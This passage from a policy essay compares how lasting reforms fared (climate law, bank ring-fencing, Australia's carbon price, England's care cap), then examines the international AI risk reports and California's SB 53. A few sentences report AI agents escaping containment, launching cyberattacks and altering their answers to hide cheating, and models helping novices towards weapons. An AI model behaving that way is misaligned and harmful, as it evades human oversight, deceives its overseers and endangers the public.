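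The agreement between the parties has since broken down. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act, which she said had "loaded us with costs". Eighteen months earlier Claire Coutinho, her energy spokeswoman, was energy secretary and had written of the government's "unwavering commitment" to its climate targets. May called the promise to repeal a "retrograde step". The party turned against the act even though the Climate Change Committee's estimate of the net cost of reaching net zero had fallen to about 0.2 per cent of national income, from 1–2 per cent when it recommended the target.

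The vote on the seventh carbon budget shows how far opinion among Conservative MPs has moved. Energy secretary Ed Miliband (2026) proposed a limit of 535 million tonnes of greenhouse gases for 2038 to 2042, an average of 107 million a year and about 87 per cent below the 1990 level. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) records that the Commons approved it on 24 June by 329 votes to 93. All 85 Conservatives who voted opposed it, whereas 131 had voted for the Climate Change Act in 2008. The day before, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026), the House of Lords had voted by 61 to 60 to express regret about the order, but this did not block it.

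The present government has kept the target but cut some of the spending meant to meet it. Britain's energy bills have risen sharply with a war in the Middle East, and *Cop out?* (Paul, 2026) found that the cost of living had displaced the environment among the concerns of voters and many politicians. Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026) reports that the Chancellor, John Healey, is "unshakably committed" to net zero. But his October budget cut £1 billion, and apparently up to £4.7 billion more, from a programme to insulate and heat homes more cheaply, and £700 million from hydrogen and carbon capture. The act can force ministers to publish a credible plan, but it doesn't oblige the Treasury to fund any particular part of it.

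### The ring-fence

The ring-fence around ordinary banking also stays in place if ministers do nothing. Its main difficulty is that the banks it restricts are much more aware of it than the people it protects, who barely know it exists. In April 2025 the heads of HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK wrote to the Chancellor asking her to abolish it. Barclays did not sign the letter.

The 2013 act required an independent review soon after the ring-fence took effect. A panel under Sir Keith Skeoch, a former head of an investment company, reported in March 2022 that the ring-fence had made the big retail banks more resilient and should stay. It also found the regime "unresponsive and static" because so much of it was in legislation. The government loosened some limits in February 2025 and raised the threshold at which a bank must comply from £25 billion to £35 billion of core deposits.

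HM Treasury announced further changes in May 2026. They keep the separate company for retail banking but give it more room:

- **Growth allowance.** A ring-fenced bank could use up to 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, counting credit risk only, for activities the law now forbids it. The Treasury says this could release up to £80 billion of finance.
- **Services to customers.** Ring-fenced banks could sell a wider range of derivatives and lend to more kinds of financial company.
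- **Shared operations.** The regulator proposes to let a group share staff and systems more freely across the fence.
- **Detailed rules.** Much of the list of forbidden activities would move from legislation into the regulator's rulebook. The UK government's *Banking reforms to boost investment by billions for British businesses* contrasts this with "relying on rigid legislation".

The Treasury refused some banks' request to let the ring-fenced company lend more cheaply to the rest of its group. Other banks warned that this could damage depositors' confidence in the regime, and ministers decided that it would make the ring-fenced company and the rest of the group too dependent on each other.

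Banks want more activity inside the ring-fence partly because deposits are a cheap source of money. Research the Treasury cites found that deposits cost ring-fenced banks about 0.7 percentage points less than market borrowing between 2010 and 2019. A growing company that needs a product its ring-fenced bank can't offer has to move to another part of the group, which may charge it more. The government wants to help such companies, but the original commission wanted to stop cheap deposits from funding market activities.

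The invented bank in the previous section had £100 billion of risk-weighted assets and £10 billion of equity. If nearly all its risk were credit risk, its allowance would be about £10 billion. If it used the whole allowance on assets that regulators count at full value, and those assets lost half their worth, it would lose £5 billion, half its equity. A loss that large across a varied group of business loans is improbable, and regulators now have better means of winding up a failed bank than they had in 2011. But Paul Volcker had reminded MPs that allowances of this kind weakened America's Glass-Steagall rules.

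The changes are not yet law. According to a July consultation by HM Treasury, ministers will lay the final order on the allowance before parliament in 2027. The bill that would change the underlying legislation was still in the House of Commons in late November (UK Parliament, *Financial Services and Markets Bill*, 2026).

### A carbon price that lasted two years

The Australian economist Ross Garnaut led a climate review that Labor politicians set up in 2007, first in the states and then nationally under Kevin Rudd. He reported in September 2008, two years after the Stern Review, and recommended that companies buy permits for their emissions. Rudd reached a deal on such a scheme with the Liberal leader, Malcolm Turnbull, in November 2009. A week later the Liberals replaced Turnbull with Tony Abbott by a single vote, and the Senate rejected the bill.

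Rudd's successor, Julia Gillard, said before the 2010 election that a government she led would not introduce a carbon tax. She lost her majority, needed the Greens and independents to stay in office, and passed a carbon price in the lower house by 74 votes to 72. It began in July 2012 at A$23 a tonne. Abbott called the carbon price a broken promise, won the 2013 election on a pledge to "axe the tax", and repealed it in July 2014.

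Gillard's government had tried to protect households from the cost of the carbon price. Officials estimated that it would cost the average household A$9.90 a week and that tax cuts and benefit increases would return A$10.10. But people paid through their electricity bills, which rose by about a tenth because of the carbon price, and received the money through the tax system, so few would connect the two. Abbott then repealed the carbon price but kept the main tax cut, so households had nothing to lose from repeal.

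Companies also had little to lose from repeal. The carbon price was fixed for its first three years, and they could not save permits bought in that period for later use. If permit trading had started before the election, some firms would have owned permits that repeal would have made worthless. Abbott wanted to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public fund for clean energy, as well, but the Senate blocked him, and by then the fund had projects and borrowers.

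### A cap on care costs that never began

In England, people who need long-term care pay for it themselves until they have spent most of their savings. In July 2010 the coalition government asked a three-person commission led by the economist Andrew Dilnot to propose a fairer system. The commission reported a year later that one in ten people aged 65 would face care costs above £100,000, and that nobody could buy insurance against the risk. It recommended a lifetime limit of about £35,000 on what each person pays for care, after which the state would pay, though not for food and lodging.

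The Care Act 2014 made such a cap possible. Ministers set it at £72,000, to start in April 2016, and the Conservatives repeated the promise in their 2015 manifesto. In July 2015, two months after winning the election, they postponed it to 2020. Councils, which would have run the system, had asked for the delay because they were already short of money. The government abandoned the 2020 date in 2017. Boris Johnson revived the plan in 2021, with a cap of £86,000 from October 2023 and a new tax to pay for it. His successors cancelled the tax and postponed the cap until 2025. In July 2024 Labour's new Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, dropped it, saving about £1 billion in the following financial year.

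Parliament never voted to repeal the cap. The act let ministers decide when it would start, so each government could prevent it from starting by not signing the necessary order. No one was yet receiving help that a minister would have to take away, and most of the people who would have gained did not know they would. Burnham's plan to pay for social care out of the triple lock comes fifteen years after Dilnot reported.

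### Testing the explanations

The usual explanations for why some of these reforms last are that the parties agreed on them, people could see a benefit, the costs were hidden or shared, or an independent body had to report on progress.

| Reform, and its position in December 2026 | Did the main parties agree at the start? | Benefit people can see | Where people meet the cost | Who must report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
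| Automatic enrolment, in force | Yes | A pension account in their own name | Deductions from pay, with part from the employer | Ministers, on thresholds only |
| Delta Act, in force | Yes | Little unless a flood comes | National and water board taxes | The Delta Commissioner |
| Climate Change Act, in force, with the Conservatives pledged to repeal it | Yes | Little | Partly energy bills | The Climate Change Committee |
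| Ring-fence, in force but looser | Yes | Little unless a bank fails | The banks, then perhaps their customers | The regulator, and one independent review |
| Australian carbon price, repealed | No | Tax cuts that did not depend on it | Electricity bills | The Climate Change Authority |
| Care cap, never started | Broadly | None yet | Public budgets | Nobody outside government |

Seven or so reforms are too few to show what makes a reform last, and people remember these ones partly because of how they ended. Every reform still in force began with agreement between the main parties, and the carbon price, which lacked it, lasted two years. But agreement doesn't guarantee that a reform will last, since the care cap also had broad support and failed. Agreement can also end, as it did for the Climate Change Act. It held through five Conservative prime ministers until 2025, when the party was in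 opposition and faced competition from Reform UK, which rejects net zero.

Visible benefits protect a reform only if they would disappear with it. A worker who loses automatic enrolment loses the employer's 3 per cent pension contribution, but Australian households lost nothing they could see when the carbon price ended. Visible benefits can't be essential, because the Delta Act has lasted even though people notice almost no benefit from it from year to year. However, the 1953 flood gives the Dutch a reason to value dikes, and most reforms have no comparable event behind them.

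The way people pay seems to matter more. Automatic enrolment takes contributions before wages are paid, and the 2018 and 2019 increases came in April, when tax changes also alter take-home pay. Dutch taxpayers pay for dikes along with hundreds of other things. The Climate Change Act and the Australian carbon price both affected energy bills, which people read carefully when prices are rising, and opponents could blame climate policy for increases that came mostly from gas. The American Social Security deal of 1983 instead spread its costs over time. It raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67 so slowly that it affected nobody older than about 45, and Congress has never reversed the change, which takes its last step in 2027.

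This finding is uncomfortable because voters can't judge a cost they don't notice. The first Pensions Commission was more open than its remedy might suggest, since it set out who would pay before anyone legislated. Hiding costs is also risky. Gillard's opponents did more damage by accusing her of misleading voters than by attacking the carbon price itself.

Reports by an independent body are weak protection on their own. Australia's Climate Change Authority still existed after the country abolished the carbon price it was meant to advise on. In the United States, the Social Security trustees have forecast every year for over a decade that the pension fund's reserves will run out in the 2030s, after which benefits would fall by about a fifth, but Congress has not acted. Britain's Climate Change Committee has had more effect because the government has a legal duty to cut emissions, which the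 courts will enforce.

What happens when ministers do nothing explains the care cap better than any of the four, and it helps explain the strength of automatic enrolment and the Delta Act. It explains much less where powerful opponents want to remove the reform. Abbott had an election mandate, and the banks kept pressing their case. A rule that operates without ministers having to act protects a reform against neglect, but a reform with determined opponents also needs people who would lose from its removal.

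### When a lasting rule is a mistake

A commission should not necessarily make its reform as hard to change as possible, because commissions get things wrong and the world changes after they report. The first Pensions Commission assumed that people would mostly use their savings to buy an income for life. Since 2015 people have been free to take the money as they like, and according to the government's press release they now empty half of all pots. The commission's estimate of how much income 8 per cent would provide depended on that assumption, which is no longer generally true.

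The triple lock is the clearest case of a rule that became too strong. The coalition adopted it as a simple promise to pensioners. In 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, estimated that it would cost about £15.5 billion a year by 2030, roughly three times the original expectation. Large numbers of older voters benefit from it and know its name, which protects an expensive rule as well as it would a good one. As a result, no government dared to change it for fifteen years, and Burnham has put off his change until after an election.

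There is also a democratic objection, since people not yet born can't vote against a bad rule, any more than they can against a neglected danger. Osborne made a practical version of this argument when he opposed writing the ring-fence in detail, and a decade later Skeoch's panel found that he was partly right. A threshold fixed at £25 billion caught more banks as deposits grew, although their business had become no more dangerous.

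Scheduled reviews are the usual way to make a reform last, but the ring-fence shows their risk. The industry knows when to bring its complaints, while depositors have nobody to represent them. The Skeoch review, by outsiders, recommended keeping the fence and adjusting it. The Treasury ran the 2026 review itself, with the stated purpose of supporting growth, and loosened the fence further. It will now review the deposit threshold every three years, starting in 2028, "with a view to uprating it", so the direction is partly settled in advance.

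Having no review can be worse. Nobody had to reconsider the 8 per cent contribution, and it stayed where the first commission had put it in 2005. A 2023 act lets ministers enrol workers from the age of 18 and count their earnings from the first pound, but ministers had not used it when the second commission reported. Counting earnings from the first pound would by itself raise yearly saving for the worker on £12,000 from £461 to £960.

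A review is safest when people outside the responsible ministry carry it out, when its terms cover the levels and the timetable but leave the purpose to parliament, and when the existing rule continues if nobody reaches a decision. Dutch practice comes closest to this. The Delta Programme reconsiders its main decisions every six years against new measurements of the sea, the rivers and the climate. In its first review, in 2020, it kept the strategy and refined the measures, and work on the dikes continued while the experts debated.

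## How the international reports on AI risk are commissioned and framed

The Dutch reconsider their flood plans every six years, but AI changes too quickly for that. Two international expert groups now reassess its risks for governments about once a year. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a British summit in 2023, and the other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both assess the science and are not supposed to prescribe policy, so their work covers roughly what Britain's Pensions Commission covered in its first report, before it recommended any policy. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, chairs the first group and co-chairs the second.

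### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, declared that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They also backed a report on the state of the science, and Britain asked Bengio to chair it.

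The team has timed its editions for later summits. It published an interim report in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025, just before the one in Paris. Models then improved so quickly that the team added two updates in the autumn of 2025. The team said the field was advancing "far too fast for a single annual report", according to *Yoshua Bengio*, Transformer's interview with the chair. It published the second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026, about two weeks before a summit in Delhi.

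Governments can influence the text but can't veto it. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel that comments on drafts. A team of more than thirty writers decides what to change, and Bengio has final responsibility. Staff at the British government's AI Security Institute and at Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded, run the secretariat. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose products the writers assess, also comment on drafts.

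The advisers give only technical feedback, and the writers make no specific policy recommendations. A government can therefore take part without committing to anything, which probably helps keep rivals such as China and the United Kingdom on the same panel.

The first full edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The writers narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio explained that uncertainty is highest there, and that a narrower report would complement the UN panel's broader one.

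### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The resolution also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments where the panel must present its yearly report. The panel's forty members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

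Negotiators disagreed about how much influence governments should have over the UN's AI panel. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his side wanted governments to offer some guidance and to have a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed letting a council of governments amend the panel's wording by a two-thirds vote, but the panel ended up with full discretion over its text.

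Oweke says governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel would set its own procedures. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Britain's representative urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules.

The panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than sixty meetings online. Governments discussed the findings in Geneva the following week. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

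The resolution also bars the panel from covering military uses of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) therefore left autonomous weapons, and chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military, out of its account of catastrophic risk. The Pensions Commission, by contrast, had worked around a similar restriction from the Treasury.

### Which governments have withheld support

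The United States backed the first edition of the International AI Safety Report but declined to back the second, although American officials had commented on drafts of it in 2025. The Commerce Department, which was named in the first edition, gave no public explanation at the time.

American opposition to the UN panel also came late. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the United States did not call for a vote on the panel in August 2025, though it forced one at the same meeting on an unrelated text about the Commonwealth of Independent States. Six months later it demanded a vote on the panel's members, and its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

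The Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supports the panel but objected to its Russian member, citing his links to a state-owned bank. Seventy-two of the 193 member states did not vote.

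The American refusal matters more than the count suggests. By the UN panel's figures, American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, and the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. Two American scientists still sit on the panel, but in a personal capacity.

### How the two reports state the danger

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into three groups. Criminals and hostile states may misuse AI for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. AI may malfunction, by giving false information or, at worst, escaping human control. Its widespread use may disrupt jobs and weaken people's ability to think for themselves. The UN panel covers the same risks and gives more space to children's safety, neglected languages and the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries.

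| Subject | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks", but are improving in relevant areas | "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking" |
| Biological weapons | Several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices, and the remaining practical barriers are hard to assess | AI is lowering the expertise needed, but "the actual extent of this risk" is poorly understood |
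| Progress | By 2030 it could plausibly slow, continue at the current rate or "accelerate dramatically" | If the trend continues, AI agents will soon do tasks that take programmers days or weeks |

The executive summaries put no probability on any of the main risks. A finance minister using Charles Jones's calculation of how much to spend would not find the number that matters most to the result, the probability of catastrophe. The UN panel writes that the gap between AI's abilities and our methods of managing them "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which could mean one chance in two or one in ten thousand. The safety report is more helpful on the pace of progress, with four scenarios from the OECD and forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute.

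The reports also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues estimated that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, a minister who reads one edition just before the next comes out a year later may be relying on the half-hour figure when the true one is between 100 minutes and four hours.

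Later events also made the tone of the first row seem too mild. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, described AI agents that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. These incidents were not the lasting loss of control that the February edition describes, but a reader reassured by its wording would have been poorly prepared for them.

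Both groups build their case around an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for proof may act too late. This framing fairly reflects the state of knowledge, but it puts no pressure on anyone to decide, because a government can cite the risk of acting early to justify delay or the risk of waiting to justify a law. By contrast, the Delta Committee's account of the sea pointed towards one course of action.

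The panel's definition of AI has also drawn criticism. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that it describes AI systems as machines that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who design them. He argues that this attempt at neutrality is itself political, because governments will copy the definition into their policies. His criticism of the definition is sound, but it is less fair to the whole report, in which the panel writes that private firms make decisions about safeguards and release.

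### The climate panel as a model

Both supporters and critics have called the UN body an "IPCC for AI", after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments founded the IPCC in 1988 through two UN agencies. Its volunteer scientists assess published research in long reports, and governments nominate authors, comment on drafts and help choose the questions. Government delegates and the scientists then agree the short summary for policymakers line by line, and the scientists can refuse wording that the full report doesn't support.

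A government that has approved a sentence can hardly dismiss it later as the opinion of activists. But approval also makes the reports slower and more cautious. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the UN panel has not established its independence, and it treats government approval as a more serious threat to the IPCC's independence than the IPCC's funding.

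The IPCC also defines its likelihood terms numerically. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "virtually certain" at least 99. It separately states its confidence in a finding, based on how much evidence exists and how consistent it is. Readers can therefore see how knowledge changes between reports. In 2001 the IPCC judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to very likely in 2007 and extremely likely, at least 95 per cent, in 2013. By 2021 it called human influence on the climate unequivocal.

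AI researchers would struggle to use the scale for some risks. Climate scientists have long temperature records and physical models, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency. AI researchers could still apply the scale to narrower claims, such as whether AI agents will be able to do a week of programming by a given date, and replace "could" with a number that researchers can check in later editions.

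The AI bodies have adopted the IPCC's rule that reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. They have not adopted its line-by-line approval by governments, so no government has approved any sentence in either report. The UN panel also says that its members need not endorse every point, and Bengio's team warns that its text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including the chair. These disclaimers help a large group finish on time, but they also make the text easier for governments to ignore.

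### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

Line-by-line approval is one answer to a more general question about why decision-makers use some scientific advice and ignore the rest. David Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, compared efforts to bring science into decisions on subjects such as farming, water and climate forecasts. Advice was more likely to have influence when the people it was meant for saw three qualities in it:

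- **Relevance**, which they called salience: it answers a question that the decision-maker actually faces.
- **Credibility**: the evidence and reasoning meet scientific standards.
- **Legitimacy**: the people who produced it were unbiased and treated differing values and interests fairly.

Cash and colleagues found that efforts to make an assessment more relevant, credible or legitimate can weaken another of these qualities. For example, a panel that adds government officials may gain relevance but lose credibility among scientists. The study's evidence comes from case studies, so it can't show how much of each quality is enough. Audiences also judge these qualities differently, so an assessment may look legitimate in Brussels but not in Washington.

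The safety report is strong on credibility because more than 100 experts with differing views contributed to it. Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, both expect AI to change society much more slowly than many of their colleagues do. The report is weaker on legitimacy because one government hosts the secretariat, and Russia and most developing countries have no nominee.

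The UN panel, by contrast, has members from all five UN regions, and 117 governments voted for them. But Oweke points out that four members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies, and the panel produced its first report in about four months. The panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, without giving amounts. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

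Neither body does well on relevance, because no government has asked either one a question that it needs answered before making a decision. The assessment panels of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, do get such questions. The treaty requires its members to reassess their controls at least every four years, using advice from panels on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The technology panel's committees include engineers from companies that used the banned chemicals. Governments ask these committees when each use of a chemical could end, what could replace it, and which exceptions are still necessary.

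The members could then act quickly, because the treaty lets them tighten an existing timetable by a vote that binds everyone without new ratification. The original protocol would have halved the use of the main chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 its members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved the date to 1996. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives the technology assessments much of the credit for this acceleration.

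| Body | Who approves the text | How often it reports | What governments do with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and writers | Yearly, with updates | No set procedure |
| UN panel on AI | The panel | Yearly, with short briefs | Discuss it at the Global Dialogue |
| IPCC | Governments, line by line for the summary | Every six or seven years | Use it in UN climate talks |
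| Montreal Protocol panels | The panels | At least every four years | Reconsider the treaty's limits |

The ozone case was easier in two ways. A few companies made the chemicals, and some of them stood to profit from selling replacements, so their engineers had good reason to find that replacements would work. A few companies also dominate frontier AI, but they have no safer product to replace the risky one. Governments had also signed an ozone treaty before they asked the panels how to tighten it, whereas there is no treaty limit on AI for a panel to help revise.

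### What the reports have influenced so far

The safety report's clearest documented effect has been on other assessments. The UN panel cites it for several findings and has adopted the evidence dilemma, which the UN's press office then made central to its announcement. The first of the three tests used for earlier commissions is whether a report changes what people argue about, and the safety report has had some success on that test among officials and specialists.

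Some governments also use the report to inform the public. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises the findings on its page *International AI safety report 2026* and says they show a further need for appropriate risk management. Bengio and colleagues made no such recommendation, so the department drew that conclusion itself from their evidence.

The link to legislation is much harder to establish. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, five months before the first full edition, so that edition can't have shaped it. It could more plausibly have influenced the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which experts completed in July 2025. Bengio chaired the group that drafted the code's rules on technical safeguards, and Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the report's first edition, was a vice-chair. Because both men worked on the report and the code,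 we can't tell whether they would have written the same rules without the report.

Summits provide weaker evidence. Hosts have used the editions as background reading, but at the Paris summit in February 2025 governments did not all agree to the same commitments. Britain, which runs part of the report's secretariat, and the United States both declined to sign the closing statement. Before the Delhi summit, Bengio told Transformer that he expected no treaties from it, though he thought such meetings helped governments coordinate informally.

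It is too early to judge the UN panel, whose preliminary report was five months old in December 2026. Its findings reached governments at the Geneva dialogue because the founding resolution required a presentation, but this doesn't show that any government changed its plans.

Tama's method of counting adopted recommendations doesn't work for either body, because neither makes formal recommendations. To trace their influence, researchers have to look for governments that borrowed a definition, a threshold or an argument from them, and officials rarely name their sources.

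Government support for the safety report has a mixed record on the third test, durability. A Conservative government in Britain commissioned the report, and Labour has kept it going since 2024. American support ended after Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden.

### Should the experts recommend policies?

Most of the people who design scientific panels think assessment should be kept separate from regulation. The United Nations University (2025) reviewed earlier panels and argued that this separation protects scientific credibility. Diplomats took a similar view in February 2026, saying that the UN panel's value lay in clarifying risks, opportunities and trade-offs, according to the *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026).

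There are good reasons for this restraint. Computer scientists can estimate how often a safeguard fails, but they have no special authority to decide how much economic growth a country should give up for a more reliable one. The UN panel also found little evidence of how well AI governance instruments work, though it counted more than forty types, from laws to voluntary codes. If it recommended a licensing system, it would lend its scientific reputation to a measure that nobody has tested on AI.

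However, Tama found that American commissions were influential when they gave politicians a single proposal to agree on, which a list of risks doesn't do. The Pensions Commission withheld its proposals at first, but the same three people published a plan a year later, whereas nobody has the job of following the AI risk reports with a plan.

The advice missing from the reports comes from individuals, who don't have to defend it before a panel. When the UN panel released its findings, Secretary-General António Guterres drew "a single lesson" for governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). In September Bengio told the Security Council that governments should license frontier AI, as they do medicines and aircraft, and require developers to carry liability insurance. He was speaking for himself, but few listeners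 will distinguish his personal views from his role as chair.

The rule is also hard to keep. The UN panel writes that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, "may help" countries to pool money and computing power. It calls a UN-based forum for governments, scientists and developers "one promising option". A critic in Tech Policy Press treated the fund as the panel's own proposal and attacked it as inadequate. The panel was therefore criticized as if it had recommended the fund, though it had not set out the costs and alternatives that governments would need to judge it.

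The IPCC can guide action without recommending it by telling governments what it would take to meet a goal they have already chosen. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments said they would try to limit warming to 1.5°C. The IPCC reported in 2018 that this would mean cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by about 2050. British ministers then asked their climate committee for advice, and the net-zero target became law in 2019. An AI panel can't yet do the same, because governments have not agreed on a goal such as a maximum acceptable risk. It could only say what each of several possible goals would require.

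### Two reports and one chair

A year before the UN panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) argued for several assessments. Including more countries makes a report slower and less focused. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes it more rigorous but excludes the newest information, which companies hold. No single body can meet all these needs, so Carnegie proposed that the UN run an IPCC-like process with governments, alongside complementary efforts.

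The two current reports partly fit that plan. Bengio's team narrowed its subject when the UN panel appeared, and it can issue an update within months. Having two bodies also provides some insurance, because one can continue if governments stop funding the other or a political quarrel paralyses it.

Two reports take up more of the same experts' time, though, and let governments choose which one to quote. The reports say much the same thing on many points, but this agreement offers little reassurance because the authors did not reach their conclusions separately.

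The UN panel's work is not entirely independent of the 2026 safety report. Bengio worked on both, as did at least two others. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the safety report. The panel's bibliography also lists the safety report twice, under different numbers, so a reader who counts references will overestimate the support. When the panel repeats a finding from the safety report, it usually has not tested the evidence again.

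A shared chair has advantages. Bengio knows what each group is doing, can keep them from duplicating work and has a scientific reputation that few others could match. But he also has firm, public views about the danger and runs LawZero, an organisation that works on safer AI. A government that distrusts him can now dismiss both reports for the same reason. Ressa and thirty-eight other members limit his influence at the UN, but he has the final say on the safety report.

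## How national AI reviews have fared

Neither international panel is allowed to recommend a law, but some governments have appointed their own panels to recommend AI policy. Three of these have finished, and all were agenda commissions. By Tama's count, governments fully adopt the main proposals of such commissions about three times in ten. Much of a California working group's advice became law within four months. Congress adopted part of what the US National Security Commission on AI proposed. The British government accepted all 44 recommendations of a commission on AI in healthcare but has so far carried out very little.

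### California: a report between a veto and a law

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. It would have required developers to write a safety plan before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued companies whose failures led to serious harm. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them.

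He then asked three scholars to report on what California should do: Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs an AI institute at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, which probably made opponents of the bill more willing to listen to the panel and supporters of the bill less willing. The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments and released the final version on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

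*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) took its summary of the dangers largely from the International AI Safety Report, whose chair, Yoshua Bengio, also reviewed the California draft. This saved months of fact-finding. Few government advisers have used the international assessment so directly.

The group looked to history for policy lessons because AI had caused too few large harms to learn from. Tobacco companies had suppressed research on smoking, and energy companies had known more about climate change than they told the public. The group concluded that governments should draw on what companies know but have outsiders check it, an approach it called "trust but verify". It also advised policymakers to consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. In the final version, the group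 added that there was now more evidence of models helping novices make progress towards weapons and of models escaping control.

The group set out eight principles but declined to argue for or against any bill. It also left out jobs and the environmental effects of data centres. When it reported, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, as Government Technology's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study* notes. Two weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban.

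### What SB 53 took from the report

Early in 2025 Wiener had introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. In July, after the final report, he added requirements for developers to disclose their safety practices and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

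| What the working group advised | What SB 53 contains |
|---|---|
| Balance benefits against material risks | The main duties apply only to the largest developers |
| Make companies publish information about their models | Large developers publish a safety framework and must follow it; all frontier developers publish a report with each new model |
| Protect whistleblowers | Developers may not punish safety staff who report catastrophic dangers |
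| Encourage outside evaluation, and protect the evaluators from legal threats | Large developers say whether they used outside evaluators, but need not use any; evaluators get no new protection |
| Collect reports of harmful incidents | Developers tell the state's emergency office within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Revise thresholds as the technology changes | A state department recommends new definitions every year from 2027 |

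The law closely matches the report, and Newsom's office presented it as building on the report. But the report's contribution is easy to overstate, because most of these measures, including incident reports, whistleblower protection and CalCompute, had also been in SB 1047. SB 53 differs in that Wiener left out the duty to be able to shut a model down and liability for the harm a model causes. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

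The working group therefore helped decide which parts of a rejected bill a reluctant governor would sign. He might have signed a lighter bill even without the report, particularly as Anthropic had endorsed SB 53. But he had already vetoed one safety bill and needed a reason to sign another, and the timing of the July amendments is some evidence that the report had an influence.

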